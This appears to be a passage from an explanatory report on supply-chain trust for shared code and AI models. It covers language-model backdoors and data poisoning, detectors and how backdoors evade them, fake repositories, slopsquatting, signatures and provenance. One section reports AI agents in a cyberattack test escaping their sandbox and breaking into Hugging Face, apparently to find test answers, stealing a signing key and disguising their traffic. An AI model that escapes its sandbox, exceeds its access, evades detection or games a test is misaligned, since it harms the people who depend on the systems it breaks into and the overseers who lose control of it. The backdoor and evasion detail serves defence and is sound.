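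The gibberish output was almost harmless, since a user would notice it immediately. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without further training. In fine-tuning experiments, they also tested a more dangerous backdoor that made Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

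Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened it. They also left open whether subtler behaviour needs more examples, so 250 documents might not be enough to make a model write flawed code for one customer. Someone who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning a finished model and uploads it to a hub doesn't need it to survive later training unless the user trains the model further.

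### What mathematicians have proved

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, asked whether a careful customer could always find a backdoor. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the loan amount.

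They gave two ways to build such a classifier. One uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component that looks for a valid signature hidden in the application and changes the decision if it finds one. This works with any classifier. If nobody can forge the signatures, a bank that can only submit applications has no practical way to find an application on which the altered and original classifiers disagree. But the proof doesn't cover a bank that can examine the classifier's internals, where it might find the signature-checking component.

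The other construction hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. The company runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the method uses. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this works for two simple types of model. The first learns from random Fourier features, which are randomly chosen transformations of the input. The second is a neural network with a single hidden layer and random internal weights.

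Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm to solve. For random Fourier features, these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The proof for the neural network relies on the "planted clique" problem, which is to find a hidden group of points, all connected to each other, among many points connected at random. If these assumptions hold, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one.

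The proof for models with visible weights rules out a detector that works on every type of model, but it doesn't cover large language models, which have many layers and learn nearly all of their weights.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a result that favours defenders. It concerns attackers who influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which mark whether each input should set off the bad behaviour. Let V be the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. The argument has three steps:

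1. For the backdoor to work, training on some number m of labelled examples must produce a model that applies V correctly to new inputs.
2. The training procedure is therefore itself a way to learn V from m examples.
3. A defender with m labelled examples of their own can run the same procedure and obtain a close copy of V.

If V is too hard for a defender to learn from examples, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a simple secret, the attacker's and defender's success rose together as the number of examples grew, but neither did better than chance when the secret was cryptographically hard to learn.

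The defender needs a source for those labelled examples, such as an investigation after an attack. The contractor has none, because nobody yet suspects the hospital's name. Kaneko's proof also concerns working out the exact rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. It doesn't apply to attackers who write a secret directly into the weights or choose the random numbers, as Goldwasser's dishonest company does. The proof is therefore more useful against outsiders who poison training data than against a malicious developer.

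### What detectors can find

Microsoft's scanner looks for three signs of a backdoor. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so prompting them with special formatting tokens can make them reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. Second, when the trigger appears, the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and its answer becomes much more predictable. Third, partial versions of the trigger often work, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact phrase. The scanner needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour.

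According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always give the same response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing 13 in a row, and that error rate would make it unusable for a hub with millions of models. The test closest to the contractor's problem used six models with backdoors that made them write insecure code. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

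Triggers defined by meaning are harder to find than fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise that a model will reveal its trigger if it generates enough text without a prompt. The test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

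In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They assumed that the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, and found general jailbreaks instead.

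A simpler method was to try about 24,000 random tokens one at a time and rank them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The researchers had added the real trigger to the list, which a defender could not do. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The stealthiest backdoor in *ToxScreen* made a model write negatively about one famous person whenever that person came up. In the strongest version for each of six models, 55% to 100% of answers about the person were negative, compared with at most 3% of other answers. Hughes and colleagues say that searching for trigger words won't reveal this backdoor to anyone who doesn't already suspect the name.

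The contractor's model has the same kind of trigger, but the hospital knows its own name, so it could give the model the same programming tasks with that name and with an invented one, and compare how often the code has security flaws. This would take many tasks, because models write some flawed code even without a trigger. It would also fail if the trigger were something the hospital didn't think to test, such as the name of its internal network.

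A detector can also stop working once attackers know about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that reads the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew which parts of the model the method examined and planted backdoors elsewhere. The method failed on all 16 models backdoored this way, and the backdoors remained just as effective.

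Another approach is to watch a model's internal activity while it runs and stop the model when the activity looks abnormal. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that several such methods scored above 0.94 out of 1 on a simple trigger, where guessing would score 0.5. Methods that read the model's internal representations did worse when the trigger depended on context.

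Recognising a trigger also does not guarantee that an inspector can disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied triggers that made models switch from English to French or German. Some internal features could be used to identify prompts with the trigger almost perfectly, but they did not control the switch, so suppressing them would not necessarily have prevented it.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, concludes that detection and removal remain difficult and that users need several overlapping defences. One of the contractor's defences should be reviewing the code the model writes. A reviewer or an automatic test can find a missing access check without knowing whether it came from a backdoor or a mistake. The hospital has no equally simple way to check a triage model's advice.

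### Why open models still require trust

If users can't reliably find a backdoor, they might choose a developer that publishes everything. Zingg and colleagues argue that this is not enough. Their argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can read a model's weights and tell what it will do in every situation, or what its developer intended.
2. The training data is too large to inspect closely enough to find a few poisoned documents.
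3. Outsiders can't repeat the training and get the same weights, so they can't confirm that the published data and code produced the model.

They conclude that users of a fully open model must still trust its developer.

The detection results support the first premise, and the experiment with 250 documents supports the second. Zingg and colleagues add that an attacker can plant a backdoor without including the poisoned text word for word in the training data. Even if someone finds a poisoned document, the developer can plausibly say that a stranger posted it online.

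The difference from software is clearest in the third premise, because a clinic can rebuild the booking program from its source code and compare the result with the hospital's binary. The two might differ for harmless reasons, such as a different compiler version or a compilation time stored in the file, but developers can remove these differences so that the same source always produces the same binary. This practice, called reproducible builds, exposes a developer that publishes clean source code but ships a different program.

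Almost no one could afford to train a large model again, and the result would still differ from the original because of rounding. Computers store only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Different processors add numbers in different orders, and these small differences accumulate over billions of additions.

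Openness still has some value. Zingg and colleagues note that a developer can't secretly replace a model that users run on their own computers, and that a dishonest developer has to hide its backdoor from anyone who examines the published material. Their third premise could also become false, because several methods aim to let outsiders check how a developer trained a model.

### Four ways to check the training

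In proof-of-learning, the developer saves copies of the model during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats some of these stretches of training and checks that the results are close to the saved copies. Rounding can make the results differ slightly, so the check must allow some tolerance, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Zingg and colleagues judge the method too fragile to rely on. It is especially weak against backdoors, which may need only a few changes to the data.

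A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing anything else about it. In principle, a developer could use one to prove how it trained a model without publishing the data. This would be the strongest of the four methods, but producing the proof costs too much to be practical.

Verifiable training removes the rounding problem by making every computer do the arithmetic in the same order. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 1.6 billion weights that the company Gensyn trained this way. Anyone can repeat a training step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches the published record exactly. Training took about a month on 48 high-end processors and ran about five times slower than with standard software. Partly because of this slowdown, Gensyn used far less training text than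 the developers of a comparable model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests.

No single auditor could repeat all 80,957 steps on one machine, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. If a developer had slipped undisclosed text into 250 of the steps, auditors who checked a random 1% of all steps would have a 92% chance of catching it (1 − 0.99²⁵⁰), but only about a 10% chance if the text were in ten steps. Auditors also depend on Gensyn's own arithmetic library, which the company describes as proprietary.

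Attested training relies on special hardware instead of repetition. The developer trains the model inside a protected part of a processor, which measures the code, data and resulting weights and signs a report on them with a key certified by the manufacturer. Users can then compare the report with what the developer published. They have to trust the manufacturer and the hardware's resistance to attack, rather than the developer's account of the training. So far, researchers have demonstrated this only for small models and for fine-tuning. Zingg and colleagues think newer processors may soon remove this limit.

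Even a perfect check would show only that the stated code and data produced the weights. How much this helps against a backdoor depends on how the backdoor was inserted.

| How the backdoor got in | Would a complete check of the training reveal it? |
|---|---|
| The developer trained on documents it didn't publish | Yes, some steps would not match |
| Someone altered the weights after training | Yes, the final weights would not match |
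| The developer chose the random numbers to hide a backdoor | Only if the check also covers where the numbers came from |
| The published data contains poisoned documents | No, every step would match |

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, or that several parties could generate them together. Poisoned documents in published data have no similar fix, because someone still has to find them. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, although it establishes exactly which data could have caused them.

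For the contractor, attested or verifiable training would rule out the possibility that the developer secretly trained on examples naming the hospital. If the developer published its training data, the hospital could search the data for its own name, but the search is only worthwhile if the developer really used that data. Checking the training therefore makes open data much more useful.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

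Publishing source code doesn't prevent hidden behaviour either. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools that most versions of Linux include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful improvements and became one of the project's maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions that contained a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a private key run commands through the remote login service without a password.

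Jia Tan divided the backdoor between two places. The harmful machine code was in the public repository, disguised as damaged compressed files used to test the software. Reviewers had no reason to read these files and would have learned little from them. The script that extracted the code and added it to the program appeared only in the packages that Linux distributors download to build the software. Such packages normally contain some generated files that aren't in the repository, so an extra script didn't stand out.

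Reproducible builds alone would not have exposed the backdoor. Anyone who rebuilt the program from the downloaded package would have run the same script and obtained the same backdoored binary. A match shows that a binary came from particular source files, not that the files are safe. Distributors would also have had to compare the package with the repository, or build directly from the repository.

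Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. While testing database software, Freund noticed that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking about half a second longer than usual. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils, found the script and the disguised files, and reported the backdoor on a public mailing list on 29 March 2024. By then the backdoored versions had mainly reached test and frequently updated editions of Linux, not the stable editions that most servers run.

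Openness made the investigation much faster, although it did not prevent the attack, which no reviewer of the public code caught. Freund could trace the slow logins to particular files. Others could then read everything Jia Tan had contributed, find another suspicious change that weakened a security feature, and identify the last version from before Jia Tan's involvement, although the records did not reveal who Jia Tan was. Distributors withdrew the affected versions within days.

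An investigator who caught the contractor's model writing flawed code for the hospital would have much less evidence to trace than with source code. The weights have no record of who changed them and when, and no line that could be deleted to remove the backdoor. If the developer had published its training data, the investigator could search it for the hospital's name and might find the documents that caused the behaviour. Removing the backdoor reliably would still mean training the model again.

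## How fakes and noise erode trust in shared code and models

Jia Tan spent more than two years earning enough trust to put a backdoor in XZ Utils. Most attackers use a faster method, which is to fake the signs people use to choose a download, such as a familiar name, a high download count or a clean scan.

In a polluted information environment, false copies, false names, false popularity and false warnings are so common that ordinary signs of quality no longer help people tell good files from bad ones. A sign helps only if it is more common among good files than among bad ones. Suppose a clinic searches a hub for a hospital's triage model, and nine in ten of the results are genuine. If 90% of genuine copies but only 9% of fakes have more than 1,000 downloads, a high count raises the odds that a copy is genuine tenfold, from 9 to 1 to 90 to 1. If attackers inflate the counts until 90% of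 fakes also pass 1,000, a high count no longer changes the odds, which stay at 9 to 1.

Fakes and noise can be spread unevenly. Malspark's scan found only about one malicious model in 45,000 GGUF repositories, but people rarely pick a model at random. They choose from search results and lists of popular projects, so attackers target those.

### How honest publishers lose

The economist George Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how bad goods can drive out good ones when buyers can't tell them apart. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad used car. Suppose owners value their used cars at anywhere from £0 to £2,000, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. If buyers could see a car's quality, every owner could find a buyer.

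Since buyers can't tell how good each car is, all the cars have to sell at the same price. At £1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. Those cars are worth £500 on average to their owners and £750 to buyers, so buyers won't pay £1,000. If the price drops to £750, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw, and the rest are worth only about £560 to buyers. The same thing happens at every price, so nobody trades.

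Shared models are usually free, but a clinic still risks a loss each time it tries one. Let h be the share of genuine models among those it can't tell apart, B the benefit of a genuine one and L the loss from a malicious one. Downloading is worthwhile only if:

h · B > (1 − h) · L

If a good triage model saves a clinic £10,000 and a malicious one costs it £990,000, using models from unknown publishers is worthwhile only if more than 99% of those publishers are honest. At 98%, the clinic should avoid them all. A small hospital that tested its model carefully would then get no users, so it would have less reason to test the next one, or to publish it at all, which would lower the honest share further.

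Akerlof noted that guarantees, brand names and licences can counteract this. Users of a hub can retreat to a few famous publishers, so downloads will probably concentrate on those publishers rather than collapse, and unknown honest publishers will be hurt most. The argument also assumes that users know about the fakes and become cautious, but many of the people in the cases below were not cautious enough. Those cases show that attackers attracted downloads, but not that honest publishers lost them.

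### Copies of well-known models

In October 2026, Pluto Security reported 31 malicious repositories on Hugging Face that posed as small test versions of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2. Seven accounts had uploaded them since September, according to a Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*. The attacker targeted servers with graphics processors, whose owners often run models through Xinference and GPUStack.

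The most popular fake contained no model. If a user allowed custom loading code, a script installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker. The script disguised the miner as a Linux system process, restarted it whenever it stopped and deleted any rival miners. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access. The scanners on Hugging Face looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and missed harmful behaviour written in ordinary Python.

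Pluto found the first wave because the attacker had accidentally left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the linked accounts, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. A later version could escape from a container, a common way of isolating programs, and take over the host server.

The fakes had more than 32,000 downloads in total, 28,412 of them for the most popular one. Pluto warned that the download count is not the number of infected servers, and the damage appears modest based on its other figures. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. Pluto also saw nine machines, probably belonging to one owner, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed.

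Attackers had already disguised malware as Qwen2 in March. The fake with 108 downloads that ModelShield caught held a single 10.2-kilobyte file and no real weights, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026). The smallest standard Qwen2 model is about a gigabyte, so anyone who checked the file size could have suspected a fake. Every scanner on Hugging Face had either reported no issue or not yet finished.

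A model's description is even easier to copy than its name. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake OpenAI release of May 2026 imitated a real product called Privacy Filter and reproduced its model card, the page that describes a model, almost word for word. Good documentation is usually a sign of a careful publisher, but this attacker only had to copy it.

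Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how an attacker can also take over a name that a publisher abandoned by deleting or transferring an account. The attacker registers the name, recreates the old model's address, and puts a malicious model there. Any clinic whose software fetches the model by name alone would then install the replacement, even if nobody mistyped the name.

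### Package names that AI invents

Most programs use packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Attackers have long registered names that differ from a popular package's name by a letter or two and waited for programmers to mistype, a method called typosquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) describes a newer version called slopsquatting, in which attackers register package names that language models make up. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

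An attacker asks popular models for code and collects the names of any packages in it that don't exist. Models tend to repeat the same made-up names, so other users are likely to get them later. The attacker registers packages under those names and fills them with malware. An AI agent that can install software without approval may then download one before anyone has seen its name.

In the largest study, 19.7% of the packages that 16 models recommended did not exist, according to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026). The models, which were from 2024, invented 205,474 different names. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* repeats the test with the same prompts on models from 2026 and finds that the problem is smaller but persists.

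*Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested coding models that run on a user's own computer. Its detector flagged 179 of 823 recommended packages (21.7%) as invented. Half of these (about 11% of all recommendations) did not exist on PyPI. The other half existed but had suspicious records, including "pil", which a programmer could easily confuse with the image library Pillow. One flagged name, "taskgraph", belongs to a Mozilla project, so a suspicious record doesn't prove an attack. But the result shows why checking that a package exists is a poor defence, since an attacker can register an invented name.

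A package name invented by an AI model can spread without an attacker's help. In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, registered "react-codeshift" on npm after seeing AI tools recommend it. A model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. The name first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written "skills", which are files of instructions for AI agents. It spread to 237 GitHub repositories as people copied and modified the skills, and agents tried to install the package, according to DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack*.

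Eriksen's package was harmless. DZone also describes a malicious one, "unused-imports", but says the attacker registered it to catch developers who confuse it with the real package eslint-plugin-unused-imports, which is closer to typosquatting. There is therefore stronger evidence that slopsquatting would work than that attackers have used it widely.

### Bought stars and downloads

GitHub users can star projects, and projects that quickly gain many stars appear on a trending list. Within two hours on 30 November 2026, nine new accounts posted what looked like Windows versions of popular AI tools, including Qwen and DeepSeek-R1. InsiderLLM's *Fake 'Local AI' Repos on GitHub Trending* reports that these repositories reached GitHub's popular lists with bought stars. The repositories held no real code. They sent visitors to other sites that displayed instructions to paste a command into Windows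 or open a password-protected file.

The fake Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thought the fake's 244,000 downloads and 667 likes were "almost certainly artificially inflated", according to a news article republished by longform.social. If so, the download count is evidence of how well the attacker manipulated the list, but is a poor measure of how many people ran the malware.

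Attackers can also rely on volume. Thousands of pages on Hugging Face and GitHub offered game cheats but led to malware that steals information (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*). Removing pages one at a time barely slows attackers who can make them this easily.

InsiderLLM suggests treating these as warning signs: a new account, no released versions, a download hosted elsewhere, and hundreds of stars with no watchers (people who get updates on the project). These signs are useful for now, but attackers could start faking watchers too, or wait until their accounts are no longer new. Signs that are harder to fake, such as years of useful contributions, stay reliable for longer, although Jia Tan was willing to do even that work.

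### Bug reports that waste time

Maintainers depend on strangers to tell them about flaws. A language model can write a convincing report of a nonexistent flaw in seconds, but a maintainer may need hours to refute it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that the project received about two security reports a week, and that about 5% of that year's reports had proved genuine by July. Three or four people usually examined each one. If three people spent an hour each on every report, curl's volunteers would spend about 60 hours to find one real flaw.

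Stenberg ended curl's cash rewards for security reports in January 2026, hoping to remove the incentive to send junk. People who found real flaws also lost the reward, the kind of loss Akerlof predicted for honest sellers.

Some AI-written reports are valid. Curl's maintainers confirmed about a quarter of the Project Glasswing reports they had assessed by November, compared with 5% of reports the previous year. The two figures cover different sources, so the difference doesn't establish that AI-written reports in general have improved. Even if a quarter of the reports are valid, a large enough number can overwhelm a small project.

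### Why most alarms can be false

A hub could try to clear out the fakes by scanning everything, but malicious files are so rare that even an accurate scanner would mostly raise false alarms. Take the five malicious models among the 226,310 GGUF repositories that Faisal reports. Suppose a scanner catches all five and wrongly flags just 1% of the harmless ones:

false alarms = 0.01 × 226,305 ≈ 2,263

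share of alarms that are real = 5 / (5 + 2,263) ≈ 0.22%

Only about one alarm in 450 is real. At ten minutes per alarm, a reviewer would need about 378 hours, or more than nine working weeks, to check them all and find five files. A scanner's overall accuracy doesn't show how useful it is here, because a scanner that labeled every file safe would be right 99.998% of the time.

For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless model in 45,000. If a second scanner had the same 1% error rate and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, only about 23 harmless models would be flagged by both, so five of 28 alarms would be real. But harmless models with unusual code tend to set off several scanners, which makes a second scanner much less useful.

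Reviewers can raise the share of alarms that are real by scanning where malware is more common. If all five malicious models were among 2,000 "uncensored" models from new accounts, scanning only those would produce about 20 false alarms, and one alarm in five would be real. However, the hub would miss any malicious models elsewhere. Scanning every repository with a 1% error rate would produce only about one real alarm in 46, even if 50 models were malicious.

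If a hub published every warning, the false alarms would scare users away from more than 2,000 honest publishers. Users who see many false alarms also learn to ignore real warnings.

### What hashes, signatures and provenance records prove

A clinic can check whether a file is the one it meant to get, instead of searching for bad files. A hash is the simplest tool for this. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-digit binary number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. The hospital publishes the hash of its triage model, and the clinic calculates the hash of its download and compares the two.

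A match proves that the clinic has the exact file whose hash it was given, but not who made that file. If the clinic reads the hash on the same page as the download, an attacker who controls that page can change both. The clinic is much better protected if it takes the hash from the hospital's own website or records the hash of a version it has already tested. The second method also protects against the reuse of abandoned names, because the replacement model would have a different hash.

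A digital signature adds a link to a person or organisation. It uses a pair of keys:

1. The hospital creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone.
2. It calculates the model's hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature.
3. The clinic calculates the hash of its own copy and uses the public key to check that the signature fits it.

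A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed this exact file. The clinic still has to know whose signature to expect, and it needs a reliable way to confirm that the public key belongs to the hospital. The attacker behind the fake Qwen2 models could have produced valid signatures for all 31 repositories with their own key.

A model usually consists of many files, and an attacker may alter only the chat template or the loading code. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released OpenSSF Model Signing, a standard for detecting such changes. The publisher's software lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list, so a changed template fails the check just as changed weights do. The chip company Nvidia signs models in its catalogue this way.

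The standard works with ordinary keys or with Sigstore, a free service that lets publishers sign files without having to guard a key for years. The hospital logs in with an existing account, such as work email. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the account to a temporary key and expires after about ten minutes. The hospital's software signs the model, discards the key and enters the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. The clinic then learns that someone who could log in to the hospital's account signed the file at that time.

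Provenance records describe how a file was made. In-toto, a framework that Torres-Arias and colleagues introduced in 2019, provides a format for signed statements about each step, including its inputs and outputs. For the booking program, a record might list the build service, the version of the source it compiled, and the hash of the resulting binary. A related standard, SLSA, grades such records. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, the build service signs it, and at the third, the service also keeps the signing key out of reach of the people whose code it builds.

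A sound provenance record proves that the build service made this file from these inputs, if the service is trustworthy and secure. Like a reproducible build, it doesn't prove that the inputs are safe. A record of a model's training data and code also depends on the developer's honesty, unless the developer used one of the methods for checking training. None of the three tools can reveal a backdoor that the hospital unknowingly trained into its own model.

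### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and gained enough access to threaten files that millions of people download. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters switched off. The agents escaped from the test through a flaw in a server that supplied software packages, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI concluded that they were looking for the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged its models' role on 21 July, as Fortune (2026) reported.

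The agents carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises Hugging Face's findings. The agents obtained permission to change the company's source code and opened a proposed change to see how its automatic build system would react. They also stole a signing key and used it to make their own login tokens. Several security tools raised alerts, but nobody gave them enough priority or connected them in time.

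Permission to change files does not prove that anyone changed them. Hugging Face reviewed its code and found no unauthorised changes, and the hashes of its published packages and container images matched the expected values. This is strong evidence that those files were not altered, provided the agents could not also change the list of expected hashes.

Users have uploaded millions of models to Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports "no evidence of tampering" with public models or datasets. This is weaker reassurance, because it depends on how thoroughly the company searched. The agents had disguised their traffic so well that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets they took. Commercial AI models refused to help analyse the attack, so investigators decoded the rest with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines.

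Outside specialists assisted both companies but had published no findings by mid-August. The available evidence indicates that the agents could have altered some of Hugging Face's own software but did not, and that they probably did not alter users' models. A clinic that had recorded the hash of its triage model before 9 July could check in minutes whether the model had changed, without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

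### A correctly signed file from a stolen account

The login tokens that the agents made were cryptographically valid. Hugging Face's systems could check them correctly and still let the wrong party in, because a signature proves that the signer has the key, and the agents had it. The same thing could happen to a publisher. If a thief took over the hospital's account on a hub and uploaded an altered triage model, what the clinic could detect would depend on what else the thief controlled.

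| What the thief controls | Hash shown on the hub | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hub account | Matches the altered file | Missing or invalid | Missing or invalid |
| The hub account and the signing key | Matches | Valid | Missing or invalid, if a separate build service signs it |
| The source code and build service as well | Matches | Valid | Valid, and lists the altered source |

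In the first row, the signature protects the clinic only if its software rejects unsigned files, since otherwise the thief can leave the signature out. In the second row, the file is correctly signed but still malicious. Sigstore would not prevent this if the thief controlled the email account that the hospital signs with, since the thief could log in and get a new certificate. In the third row, all the checks pass, as they would have for a malicious maintainer like Jia Tan. The record would still help investigators find the altered source afterwards.

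The hospital can make the case in the second row less likely by keeping its signing key on a separate device and requiring two people to approve each release. It can also watch Sigstore's public log for signatures it didn't make. This won't stop the first few downloads, but it could reveal the theft within minutes instead of months. The clinic can protect itself by keeping the version whose hash it recorded and waiting a few days before installing a new one, though waiting is risky when the new version fixes a serious flaw.

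After a theft, the hospital has to tell clinics which signatures to reject. With an ordinary key and no trusted record of time, it would have to withdraw every signature made with that key, because the thief could backdate new ones. A public log avoids this by recording when each signature appeared, so clinics can keep trusting those from before the theft. Clinics still have to find and replace any altered copies they already installed.

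## Letting others check a system without giving them a copy

A clinic can use a valid signature to confirm who released the triage model, but not whether the model gives good advice. Someone has to examine the model to find that out, and the simplest way to let them is to give them a copy. Developers have a reason to do this, because customers, regulators and business partners may refuse to rely on a system they can't check. But these people usually need only a few facts about the system, and giving them a copy discloses everything else too.

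### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies what people can gain by letting others see how they will act. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes a setting in which each player writes a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing what to do.

Suppose hospitals A and B each write a program that decides, just once, whether to share spare appointments with the other hospital or keep them. The table gives A's benefit first and B's second.

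| | B shares | B keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A keeps** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the programs can't read each other, A does better by keeping its appointments whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B shares, and 1 instead of 0 if B doesn't. The same is true for B, so both keep their appointments and get 1, although both would get 3 by sharing.

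Now suppose that the programs can read each other and A's program always shares. B writes an opportunist, which keeps its appointments if the other program shares unconditionally and shares otherwise. The opportunist reads A's code and keeps its appointments, so B gets 5 and A gets nothing.

A could instead use a program that Critch and colleagues call DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It searches all proofs up to a set length for one that the other program will share with it. It shares if it finds such a proof and keeps its appointments otherwise. Since this program doesn't share unconditionally, B's opportunist now shares. A's program finds a short proof that B's will share, because this follows directly from B's code, and so it shares too. Both hospitals get 3. If B switched to a program that always keeps its appointments, A's program would find no proof and keep its appointments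 too, and B would get only 1.

No opponent can exploit DUPOC. It shares only after finding a valid proof that the other program will share, so it never shares with one that won't.

Two copies of DUPOC also cooperate with each other, which is surprising because each needs a proof about the other before it will share. The explanation is Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a proof system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs share". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and share, making the statement true. By the theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the programs find it if they can search long enough. An older design cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is too fragile for practical use because changing one character of the code would end the cooperation.

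If the search limit is too low, DUPOC can't find a proof that its partner will share, even when the partner always does, so it keeps its appointments instead of sharing them. Human reviewers have a similar problem with code that is too long or obscure to understand in the time they have.

The model assumes that the code each program reads is the code the other runs. It also assumes that readers use the code only to predict behaviour, but a real reader can also search it for flaws. If A's program had a bug that made it accept an invalid proof, B could find the bug by reading the code and write a program that exploits it, so that A would share and get nothing. Nobody can yet prove how a large language model will behave on every input, so an AI developer can't offer the kind of proof that DUPOC looks for.

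The example also suggests ways to disclose less. A's program needs proof that B will share, and reading B's code is only one way to get it. B would not have to give A a copy if B could prove this without revealing its code, or if both hospitals trusted a third party to read the code.

### Reading source code under supervision

Governments have used trusted readers for years to check foreign software. From 2010, security-cleared staff at a centre in Banbury, England, examined the source code of telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, which owned and funded the centre. In 2018 and 2019, the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the risks to national security. The reviewers had found serious defects in how Huawei wrote software. They also had trouble confirming that British networks were running the same code they had read. Open-source game theory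 assumes that the code read is the code that runs.

Reuters reported in October 2017 that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) had let a Russian company, acting on behalf of a Russian defence agency, inspect the source code of ArcSight, a product that the Pentagon used to detect cyberattacks. HPE needed the review to sell ArcSight to Russia's public sector. It said that the reviewers had worked under close supervision at an HPE site outside Russia, and that no code had left the building. Former US intelligence officials and independent security experts said that the review could still have helped Russia find weaknesses. Reuters found no attack that the review had made possible.

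Both sides could be right, because supervision can stop reviewers from copying code but not from remembering what they read. If a reviewer notices that the hospital's booking program doesn't check who is asking for an appointment record, they can describe the flaw in one sentence after they leave. Supervision protects weights much better, because nobody can memorise them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, makes the related point in a study of how to protect model weights that an engineer can memorise a model's architecture (the structure of its layers), but the weights of a leading model fill terabytes.

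### Testing a model through its answers

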